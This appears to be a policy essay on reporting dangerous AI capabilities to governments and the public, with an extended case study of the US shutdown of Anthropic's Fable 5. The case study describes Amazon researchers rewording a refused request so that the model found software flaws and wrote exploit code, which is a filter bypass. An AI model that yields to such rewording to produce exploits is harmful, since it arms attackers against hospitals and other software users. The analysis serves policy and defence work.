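The EU's AI Act covers dangers that have not yet caused harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their harmful results, but a separate provision lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The virologist's finding could fit this provision well, but only the panel can issue an alert. She would have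 to persuade the panel to take up her case, or report a suspected breach of the Act through the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool.

The British institute and CAISI have suitable experts but fewer powers. The UK government set up its institute to test models and has said the institute is not a regulator. The US Commerce Department described CAISI in 2025 as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and CAISI works with developers under voluntary agreements. Both bodies could probably judge a biological finding better than an emergency-services office. Neither has to tell a finder what it concluded or whether it passed the report on.

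An American could also call the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each of its field offices. That is the right choice if somebody appears to be planning an attack, but the virologist has found a product that would help an attacker and has no suspect to report.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, is the newest US framework for dangerous AI capabilities. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. It also required agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to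 these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order does not mention biology. It rules out mandatory licences for releasing models, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that it places no immediate regulatory obligations on developers. The testing scheme is designed for companies with models still in development, so an outsider who discovers something about a model already on sale has no role in it.

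The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. Officials had not yet explained who would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first.

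*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle handles only software flaws that AI has discovered. People reporting ordinary flaws should still use VINCE, the online platform that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses to share reports with vendors. Victims of an attack should use the existing incident-reporting channels.

For example, suppose a student finds that a public chatbot can discover security holes in hospital software and write working attacks on them. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes how the agency collects a report of each hole, analyses it, works with the vendor on a fix, allows time for users to apply the fix, and then aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and the student. Even if that process closed every hole the student reported, the chatbot would be just as able to find more, because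 nobody in the process is responsible for it.

The official channels therefore leave most capability findings without a clear recipient. California accepts reports from the public, and the EU recognises a danger before it causes harm, but no channel in the table does both and also requires an official to respond. The problem is worse in biology than in cybersecurity, where CISA can at least deal with the flaws a model finds. Hersman writes that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks even with each other.

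Former officials have noticed the gap. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for government action before a crisis. Sherwood-Randall (2024), then Biden's homeland security adviser, warned in a speech that biological threats would become more widely distributed. She later led *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), which has a section on critical gaps in handling the biological risks of general-purpose models.

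### Would a government keep the finding for itself?

Governments have sometimes used security flaws instead of getting them fixed. The NSA knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, around it. The agency warned Microsoft only after the tool was stolen. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England.

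The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules date from November 2017, to decide whether to tell a vendor about a software flaw or keep it secret. When an agency learns of a flaw that is not publicly known, representatives of intelligence, military and civilian agencies weigh the value of using it against the danger to everyone who runs the software. In the first figures it made public, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. It did not report how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell what share it discloses.

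China's rules are stricter. Since September 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4Shell flaw and told the American foundation that maintained the affected software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

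*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. In 2022, Microsoft had reported that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rule was a likely cause. The timing fits that explanation, but it does not prove that hackers used any particular flaw because a company had reported it.

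These examples are more worrying for a cyber finding than for the virologist's. A secret software flaw is valuable to a spy agency because it lets the agency break into other people's computers until the vendor fixes it. A way to make a chatbot find such flaws could be valuable for the same reason. This is awkward in the United States, where the NSA both judges which models are dangerous and breaks into foreign networks. A state with a biological weapons programme already employs virologists, so it would gain less from a chatbot that knows what they know. Such a programme would also violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

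The finder can make it harder for a government to keep the finding secret by telling the developer and the government at about the same time, and letting each know that the other has the report. An agency can't quietly preserve a weakness that the developer is already fixing. If the finder suspects that an agency wants the capability, she can give it the main claim and the evidence but share the method only with the developer. Withholding the method offers less protection with an open-weight model, because the agency can download the model and experiment for as long as it likes.

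### What the finder may lawfully send

A finder could break the law by sending a government too much detail. The export controls that delayed the H5N1 papers may also cover a chatbot's detailed instructions for producing a listed pathogen. A US citizen who sends those instructions to a US agency inside the country is usually not exporting them, but sending them to London or Brussels may be an export. US rules exempt published information, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's private answer counts as published, even if the model assembled it from public papers.

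Companies have the same problem. Hersman warns that a developer could face civil penalties or prosecution for sharing controlled findings, which makes silence legally safer.

Nuclear findings are riskier still, because US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produced it. The government relied on this rule in 1979 when it sued to stop the *Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, though it later dropped the case. Biology has no equivalent rule, so the virologist's transcript does not become restricted just because it is dangerous.

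Criminal liability usually depends on purpose. In the United States, it is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used in a violent crime or knows that the learner intends to use it that way. A good-faith warning to an official falls well outside that law. Britain's Terrorism Act is riskier for someone who finds a dangerous capability, because merely recording information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and someone who tested a chatbot to report a danger would have a good argument that she had one, but she might be arrested before she could make it.

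The simplest precaution is for the virologist to leave the output out of her first message and ask for a lawful and secure way to send the rest, as she could with the developer. Officials may not need the output at all, because they can ask the chatbot her questions themselves.

She also has to send enough detail for someone to check the finding. *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes demonstrations in which an outside group showed officials chatbots producing apparently dangerous biological instructions. The journalist who watched one could not tell whether the recipes would work. Google said it could not verify the results because it had not been able to review the research. An official who sees only the alarming output can't verify it either, and the developer can't fix a problem it hasn't been shown.

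### Leaks, missing experts and foreign finders

Agencies don't always keep secrets. Politico published a nearly identical draft of Executive Order 14409 eleven days before Trump signed it (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). A leaked policy does far less harm than a leaked protocol, and officials guard classified material more carefully. But hackers can break in without an official's help. In December 2026, Congress questioned financial regulators after a breach of a system at the Treasury, which the order had put in charge of forming the clearinghouse (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). Even if the intruders got nowhere near Gold Eagle, a finder has reason to ask where her report will be stored.

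The loss of experts may be a bigger problem in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House biosecurity team shrank rapidly after Trump returned to office. Three former officials said that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The New York Times found that several leading specialists had left the executive branch in 2025 without being replaced, and that budget requests for biodefence had fallen by nearly half. A White House official told the paper that staff on the National Security Council and in several agencies still worked on biodefence.

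CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has also shrunk, losing a third of its staff according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The center adds that Executive Order 14409 does not explain how CISA will staff its new work. A report could therefore reach the right office and wait because nobody is free to read it.

This is a reason to choose the recipient carefully and set a date for trying another, but a poor reason to avoid telling any government. A short-staffed agency can still call the developer, who is likely to answer an official's call faster than a stranger's email. The virologist's reviewers can help by writing a one-page assessment that a non-specialist could act on.

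A finder abroad may have no agency that she trusts, or none that understands the subject. A scientist in an EU country can report to the AI Office. A scientist in a country with no AI institute could write to the British one, which has a working relationship with CAISI, but her own government might regard telling a foreign state about a possible weapons problem as disloyal or illegal. In China, she could be punished under the rule on software flaws if officials decided that it covered weaknesses in AI models. In such cases the developer may be the only one she can safely tell, and she could ask it to inform the authorities in its own country.

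### Hersman's Threat Fusion Center

In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Hersman proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which government and AI companies would exchange classified information. She describes the dispute as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along. She would start with biology, because the risk is widely expected and nobody has built the necessary channel.

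Companies would share capability findings, dangerous prompts and outputs, patterns of suspicious use, and evidence that foreign governments were targeting them, but not logs that identify users. Intelligence agencies would tell the companies what hostile groups were trying to do, so the companies could design filters against real threats. The centre would have its own secure computers for testing models and a small core of staff with security clearances. It could prepare less sensitive versions of its reports for people without clearance.

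This would provide things the H5N1 reviewers lacked, including a secure place to keep the details and rules about who could see them. A company could also ask the centre whether releasing particular information would be hazardous. Hersman recognises that export and antitrust law would have to allow the exchange, and suggests legal protections like those in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law is a useful precedent, but relying on temporary protections is risky, since its provisions were due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them.

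Hersman's proposal depends on clear rules to stop anyone from using the shared information for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". Without them, a company would have a reason to report as little as possible, since any report could lead to a fine or a shutdown. Similarly, in aviation safety reporting, US pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty.

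But a government that learns of an urgent danger may need to act in ways that a company experiences as punishment. Suppose the centre confirms the virologist's finding and the developer refuses to restrict the chatbot. If the firewall prevents officials from ordering a restriction, the centre can only ask for one. If officials can order one whenever they call it protective, the promise means little to the company. The rules would have to separate fines for past conduct, which the firewall could forbid, from temporary limits on a model that is still dangerous. An independent panel could decide which kind an order is. Hersman suggests that companies and government share governance of the centre, but does not work out this case.

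Secrecy could also keep findings from people who need them. Hersman expects that only a few US citizens in each company would see the most sensitive material. Many of the engineers who build filters and many of the vaccine researchers who would need a warning are not US citizens. They could receive less sensitive versions of reports, but somebody would have to write those quickly. Otherwise a classified centre could repeat the mistake of the H5N1 plan.

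The virologist would not be a member, because Hersman designed the centre for governments and frontier companies. An outsider's finding would reach it only if a company or an agency passed it on, so if the developer had dismissed her report, the centre might never receive it. A public intake desk would fix this at little cost. It could operate outside the classified system, accept the headline claim from anyone, and send the finder a receipt and a date for a decision, even if the reasons had to stay secret. The firewall should cover her too, since she may have broken a chatbot's terms of use to obtain the evidence.

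A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to complete work on partnerships with AI companies, and Hersman hoped that officials would include the centre in that work. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. The plan did not include CISA, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not specified the group's powers.

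## When a report sets off a political response

Once a finder has reported a dangerous capability to a government, she has little say in how officials respond. They may shut down a useful product over a minor flaw or fail to act on a serious danger. Whether people call the response an overreaction often depends on their opinion of the company, so the word needs a definition people can check against the facts.

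| Test | Overreaction | Underreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The response goes beyond the danger that officials could have known about at the time | The response falls short of that danger |
| Other steps | Officials skip milder steps that were available | Officials keep to mild steps that have already failed |
| Reasons | The company and the public hear no reasons for acting | The finder hears no reasons for not acting |
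| Reversal | Nobody can easily undo the response | Nobody can undo the harm that the delay allows |

A response that fits any of these descriptions is an overreaction or an underreaction in that respect. One match may be excusable, since a government that sees an attack in progress may have to act before it can explain why. Severity matters most. The phrase "could have known at the time" means that officials aren't judged in hindsight, but they are still responsible for any check they could have run in an afternoon.

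Companies can underreact too, as xAI may have done when it answered Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report with only an automated reply.

### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, through Project Glasswing, which helps defenders find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was open to everyone, with filters to block hacking. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

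That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the new model. They reworded a request that Fable 5 had refused and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject on Thursday 11 June. He mentioned what his researchers had found, and the officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks, but he did not directly oversee AI testing (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*,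 2026). Amazon shared its report with officials that night.

Friday 12 June went roughly as follows, in Washington time:

- **Morning.** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.
- **1 pm.** The government phoned to say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". A source at the company told Axios that the caller gave no further details.
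- **5:21 pm.** A letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic would now need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees.
- **About 10 pm.** Users lost access. Anthropic could not check hundreds of millions of people's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

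Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. His letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. The department lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that customers would get the model back the next day.

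Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes those requests to an older model. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back.

### Where the accounts differ

Whether Amazon went to Anthropic before it went to the government matters a good deal, but the reporting is inconsistent. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, before Jassy's call. Two days before their article, Fortune (2026) had said only that some reports suggested this. Kahn (2026), also writing for Fortune, found it unclear when Amazon first made contact. Anthropic's published timeline doesn't settle the question, because it starts when the government learned of the report. If Amazon did tell Anthropic first, it followed the order that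 security researchers recommend but left Anthropic almost no time to respond, since Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent.

Sources also disagree about when the 90 minutes began. Axios' source says the demand came at 1 pm, before the letter, and Herrera and Nolan in effect say the same. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the letter. In either version, the models stayed online for hours after the deadline.

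Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It did not name them or say what they had found. Herrera and Nolan mention only Amazon. Six independent warnings would be much stronger evidence than one, but six companies discussing the same Amazon report would add very little. Nothing published shows which happened.

Some officials may have wanted controls before Amazon tested anything. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get access to Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when asked, but the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls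 before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post's sources were anonymous and that the paper belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. His ownership matters because Jassy's call looks less important if the controls were already coming.

In another version, officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, according to a person cited in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. According to Gizmodo, this group was probably the South Korean firm. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, describes the same report as a suspicion that such a group had already used Amazon's technique, which would be far more alarming. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in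 their conversations about the bypass.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic responded on the Friday night with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company wrote that it had seen the technique find a small number of minor flaws that were already public, and that other models could find them without any bypass. Its later retest of eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, supported this account.

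Before the letter arrived, Anthropic had also given the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's answers into working test scripts took several manual steps. She concluded that this was not a bypass and that the model had done what defenders need it to do every day.

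Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper, and Anthropic chose her, so her opinion is less independent than if both sides had picked her. But about 100 security professionals who had not seen the paper signed an open letter making a similar argument about the capability. She also predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She was half right, because Anthropic blocked the technique within three weeks, but legitimate programmers now run into the filter more often.

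According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI tried both the original filters and the new ones and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The original filters were the ones running when the government ordered the shutdown. The wording is Anthropic's, from an announcement it made as part of a settlement, and strong filters might still be too weak for a model this capable.

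### The government's case

The best argument for the shutdown starts with Anthropic's own reason for keeping Mythos from the public, which was the model's hacking ability. Fable 5 was nearly the same model behind a set of filters, so the case for selling it depended on the filters working. Within three days, a company that both sides trusted had found a way past them. An official who heard this on Thursday night could not know whether the next rewording would produce something much worse.

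Officials also say they first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. According to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, they asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that one senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". In this account, Anthropic dismissed the finding as isolated, and a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the controls.

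Anthropic's later behaviour gives this some support. It told the public on 12 June that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product, then built a filter for that bypass in less than three weeks. It could have offered to do so on the Friday. Sacks said the company had put the consumer product ahead of safety, a charge that was especially painful for Anthropic.

Officials may also have had worries they could not discuss. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. TechSpot reports that Senator Mark Warner described a briefing on 11 June where he was told that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. No agency has confirmed this. If it is true, it explains the alarm better than Amazon's report does, although how dangerous Mythos's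 full abilities are is a separate question from whether Amazon's technique had unlocked them.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He did not say whether CAISI had tried Amazon's technique before the letter went out.

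### The quarrel behind it

Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. The Pentagon then wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic went to court after the administration told federal agencies to stop using its models and named the company a supply-chain risk, a label the administration had never put on an American company.

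Many people saw the export controls as a continuation of the government's dispute with the company. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Kahn cites an unnamed source who said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that bringing her in may have made matters worse. If so, officials judged a technical opinion partly by the politics of the person who gave it.

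Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, and some facts support him. The administration had approved most of the Mythos list and, by Anthropic's own account, had not objected to the release. It lifted the controls in under three weeks. Officials told Axios that they left other companies' models alone because none had reached Mythos's level.

The quarrel probably explains why officials gave so little weight to Amodei's assurances, but it does not show that they wanted to punish him. Settling that would require seeing how they responded to a similar report about an equally capable model from a company they liked, but in June officials did not think any other company had such a model.

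Amazon's motive is also unclear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Fortune attributed more than half of Amazon's record quarterly profit to Anthropic, so the shutdown that Amazon set off was expensive for Amazon itself. Some analysts still suspected a commercial motive. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would mean that Jassy did not raise the matter unprompted. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. When Fable 5 returned, the security chief of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, praised the stronger filters in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* and said that Amazon's testers had helped to improve them.

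### Applying the four tests

On the public evidence, the response went well beyond what the severity of the finding justified. The first of Anthropic's four severity criteria, how much a bypass lets the user do beyond what other tools allow, is decisive here, and this bypass added almost nothing. Officials could have known this in time. Anthropic made the argument to them on the Friday, and CAISI, which is part of the department that wrote the letter, could have given the same code to a rival's model that afternoon. This conclusion would change if secret evidence showed that an attacker was already getting more out of Fable 5 than Amazon had.

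Officials deserve credit for first asking for a voluntary pause, but they went from that request to a control on every foreign user in a single day. They could have taken a milder step, such as ordering Anthropic to block the technique within a week or telling CAISI to report by Monday. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although a weakness in Fable 5's filters had little bearing on people who already had permission to use the model with fewer filters.

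Lutnick's letter clearly fails the test of giving reasons. Anthropic said that it contained no specific concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. According to Gizmodo, the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Just Security noted that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. On the Friday, the public had only an unnamed official's remarks to Axios. Sacks gave the first attributed explanation the next day, in a post on X.

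Commerce could do this easily because it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public comment. Kessler said that such letters also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model never leaves its servers. The Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce named two models in the letter without specifying which controlled goods they might help someone make.

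Officials reversed the order after 18 days. That is fairly quick for a government, but it was a long time for the British hospitals that, according to the MP Al Carns, had been testing Fable 5. The letter set no end date, so Anthropic had to negotiate one. Some effects outlasted the controls. Politicians in France and Britain used the episode to argue that Europe should stop depending on American models, and one researcher warned that AI companies would now be less open with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had the tools to restrict them.

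The shutdown was an overreaction by the tests of severity and reasons, and partly by the other two. Anthropic did not clearly underreact, since it had evidence that the danger was small and it explained its position. But it declined to temporarily block one kind of request, a precaution that would have harmed its customers much less than the shutdown did.

### Two responses in biology

The US government has twice halted research on dangerous pathogens, and the two halts differ from each other as much as they differ from the Fable 5 case.

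A run of laboratory accidents led to the first political response. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. The agency also disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

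The pause stopped 21 projects. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and 10 of the 21 eventually went ahead, five on flu and five on MERS. Meanwhile the NSABB studied what should replace the pause, drawing on a long assessment of risks and benefits by Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's company. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when a new review process for such research was ready.

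This response does well on most of the tests. Officials named the viruses and the kinds of experiment, published their reasons, and allowed exceptions for important work. The response was only loosely connected to the accidents, because none of them involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous. The government could answer that careless laboratories are a good reason to worry about the most dangerous things a laboratory might hold. The response's weakness is that officials tied the end of the pause to a policy that did not exist yet and took 38 months to arrive. A doctoral student whose project was not among the ten would have had to find another one.

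President Trump ordered the second halt on 5 May 2025, with an executive order on the safety of biological research. The administration cited the danger of a laboratory-made pandemic and what it called its predecessor's weak oversight; no new accident had prompted the order. The order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was in place, and it ended federal support for such work in China, Iran and other countries where officials considered oversight inadequate. The 2014 pause had covered three groups of viruses, but this one could apply to any infectious agent or toxin if the experiment might have one of seven effects, such as drug resistance, and significant consequences for society.

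Universities then had to work out what the definition included. The NIH gave grant holders until 30 June 2025 to identify projects that might fall under it. By July, according to news reports, the NIH had moved to halt dozens of pathogen studies, including research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. The order had also given the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research and 90 days to revise the rules on screening DNA orders. The office missed both deadlines, and the screening policy was still in doubt in 2026.

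The 2025 order gave public reasons, unlike the Fable 5 letter. It does worse than the 2014 pause on severity, because its wording covered many experiments with very different risks, and on reversal, because lifting the suspension depended on a document that officials failed to produce on time. It also led to an underreaction in the same field, because officials set aside the 2024 policy before a new one was ready.

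### Building a channel that reacts in proportion

These cases suggest four features of a reporting channel that would have helped in June. But most of them take time, and a dangerous model may stay in use in the meantime.

The first is written evidence. Amazon had a report, yet the finding reached the White House as a remark on a call about something else, and Anthropic heard the government's version by phone. A page stating which model the researchers tested, what it produced, and whether a weaker model produces the same thing would have given everyone the most important fact. A finder with good notes can write that page in a few hours, though it may take days if a lawyer has to check it against export rules. A document can also leak in a way that a conversation can't, so the page should leave out the method and the output itself.

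Technical staff should also see a report before cabinet members do. Bessent is responsible for the financial system and was reasonably frightened by what Jassy told him, but he had no means of testing it. Sending the report to CAISI first would probably have added a day or two, because checking whether GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws is quick. Reviewing the virologist's finding might take a week. Nobody can measure uplift in that time, so reviewers would have to settle for checking whether her transcripts are correct and whether other chatbots or a search engine give the same answers. If there are signs that somebody is preparing an attack, the reviewers should phone the political officials at once and continue testing.

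Both sides must accept the reviewers before any dispute begins. Anthropic chose Moussouris during one, and her expertise did not help her with officials who disliked her politics.

The developer then needs a real chance to reply. Amodei and his colleagues talked to officials for hours, but a company can't respond to a threat that nobody will describe to it. A fair process would give the company the written finding and perhaps 24 hours to respond. That would add a day of exposure, and a developer that wants to protect its sales will ask for more time. Officials could reduce the risk while they wait by requiring the developer to temporarily block only the kind of request in dispute. Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, so it could also have searched them for anyone else using the technique.

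The last feature is an expiry date. When an American federal court issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order lapses within 14 days unless the court extends it. An export letter could lapse the same way unless Commerce stated in writing why the danger remained. The letter would still take effect immediately, but staff would have to repeat the review every two weeks, and a busy agency might let a necessary letter lapse by accident. An expiry date suits a hosted model better than a virus experiment, which may need months of planning to restart.

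If these steps had run one after another from Thursday night, officials could have decided by about Monday, with Fable 5 still on sale over the weekend. Leaving it on sale for those three days would have done little harm with the bypass that Amazon found, but might have been disastrous with one that unlocked everything Mythos can do. The temporary block therefore has to come before the argument about severity.

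The virologist can supply some of this herself even if the government has no such procedure. She can put her finding in writing, attach her reviewers' one-page assessment, and address it to an agency's technical staff. She can say plainly what she doesn't know, especially whether a beginner could act on the answers. SecureBio expects an improvised response to be more dangerous in biology than it was for Fable 5, because biological risk is harder to observe and measure. An official who reads only that a chatbot helps with a lethal virus may shut down a tool that thousands of doctors and students use, or may dismiss the report as science fiction and do nothing.

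## What to tell the public, and what to hold back

By this point the virologist may have told the developer and a government agency, and both may be working on her finding. The chatbot's hundreds of millions of users still know nothing about the finding. She has to decide whether to tell them and, if so, how much.

### Where the two sides disagree

One reason to publish a finding is to warn the people who bear the risk. A virus made with a chatbot's help would infect people who had never used the chatbot, and they can't ask for protection from a danger nobody has told them about. Publication also lets other scientists check the claim, which matters because finders and the colleagues they consult are sometimes wrong. And it puts pressure on slow companies. Relman's confidentiality agreement kept him from using that pressure on the company whose safeguards he thought too weak.

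One argument against publishing a finding is that attackers can follow a published method as easily as anyone else. Even a warning without details may give the idea to someone who had never thought of asking a chatbot. Another is that publicity encourages alarming claims, which bring interviews to researchers, readers to newspapers and donations to campaign groups. A correction a year later gets much less notice.

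The two sides often have different parts of the finding in mind. Voters need the headline claim, and few of them could use a transcript. Attackers gain most from the method and the output, which voters don't need. Even with these parts separated, it is hard to decide how much evidence to publish and whether to name the model. Figures that help a scientist can also help an attacker. Customers can't press a company they can't identify, but if the model is named, attackers also learn which one to use.

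The headline does less harm if would-be attackers have already thought of asking AI for help. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to extract ricin, a lethal toxin, for an Islamic State attack. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. If the police are right, some attackers think of using AI without a newspaper warning to prompt them.

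### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the US milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper on 25 May 2005. The Department of Health and Human Services objected that it contained "very detailed information on vulnerability nodes" in the supply chain, as well as precise doses, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. The journal held the paper for about a month while it considered the objection, then published it on 28 June without substantive changes, as Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online*.

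By then a delay could not have kept the idea secret. Wein had described the scenario in a New York Times opinion piece in May, which started the controversy, according to the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*. The Federation of American Scientists reported that journalists also had copies of the paper.

Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued in an editorial that a terrorist would learn nothing useful about the minimum dose from the paper (CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*). He added that recent improvements in pasteurisation might destroy more of the toxin than the model assumed. Wein said that much of the information was already public and that he was proposing concrete ways to protect the milk. A department spokesman replied that the department would have to deal with the consequences if the academy was wrong. He had a point, since people who decide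 to publish information about a danger seldom have to respond to that danger themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists called Wein's opinion piece inflammatory, but it rejected the department's claim that the paper was a roadmap for terrorists, because the model simply assumed that they could make the toxin in quantity. The Federation could challenge that assumption because it could read the model. If the journal had printed only the casualty estimates, readers would have had no way to judge those alarming figures.

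No such attack has come to light in the two decades since. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because biological attacks are rare anyway and most people would have found the toxin too hard to make, whatever they had read.

### A warning nobody could check

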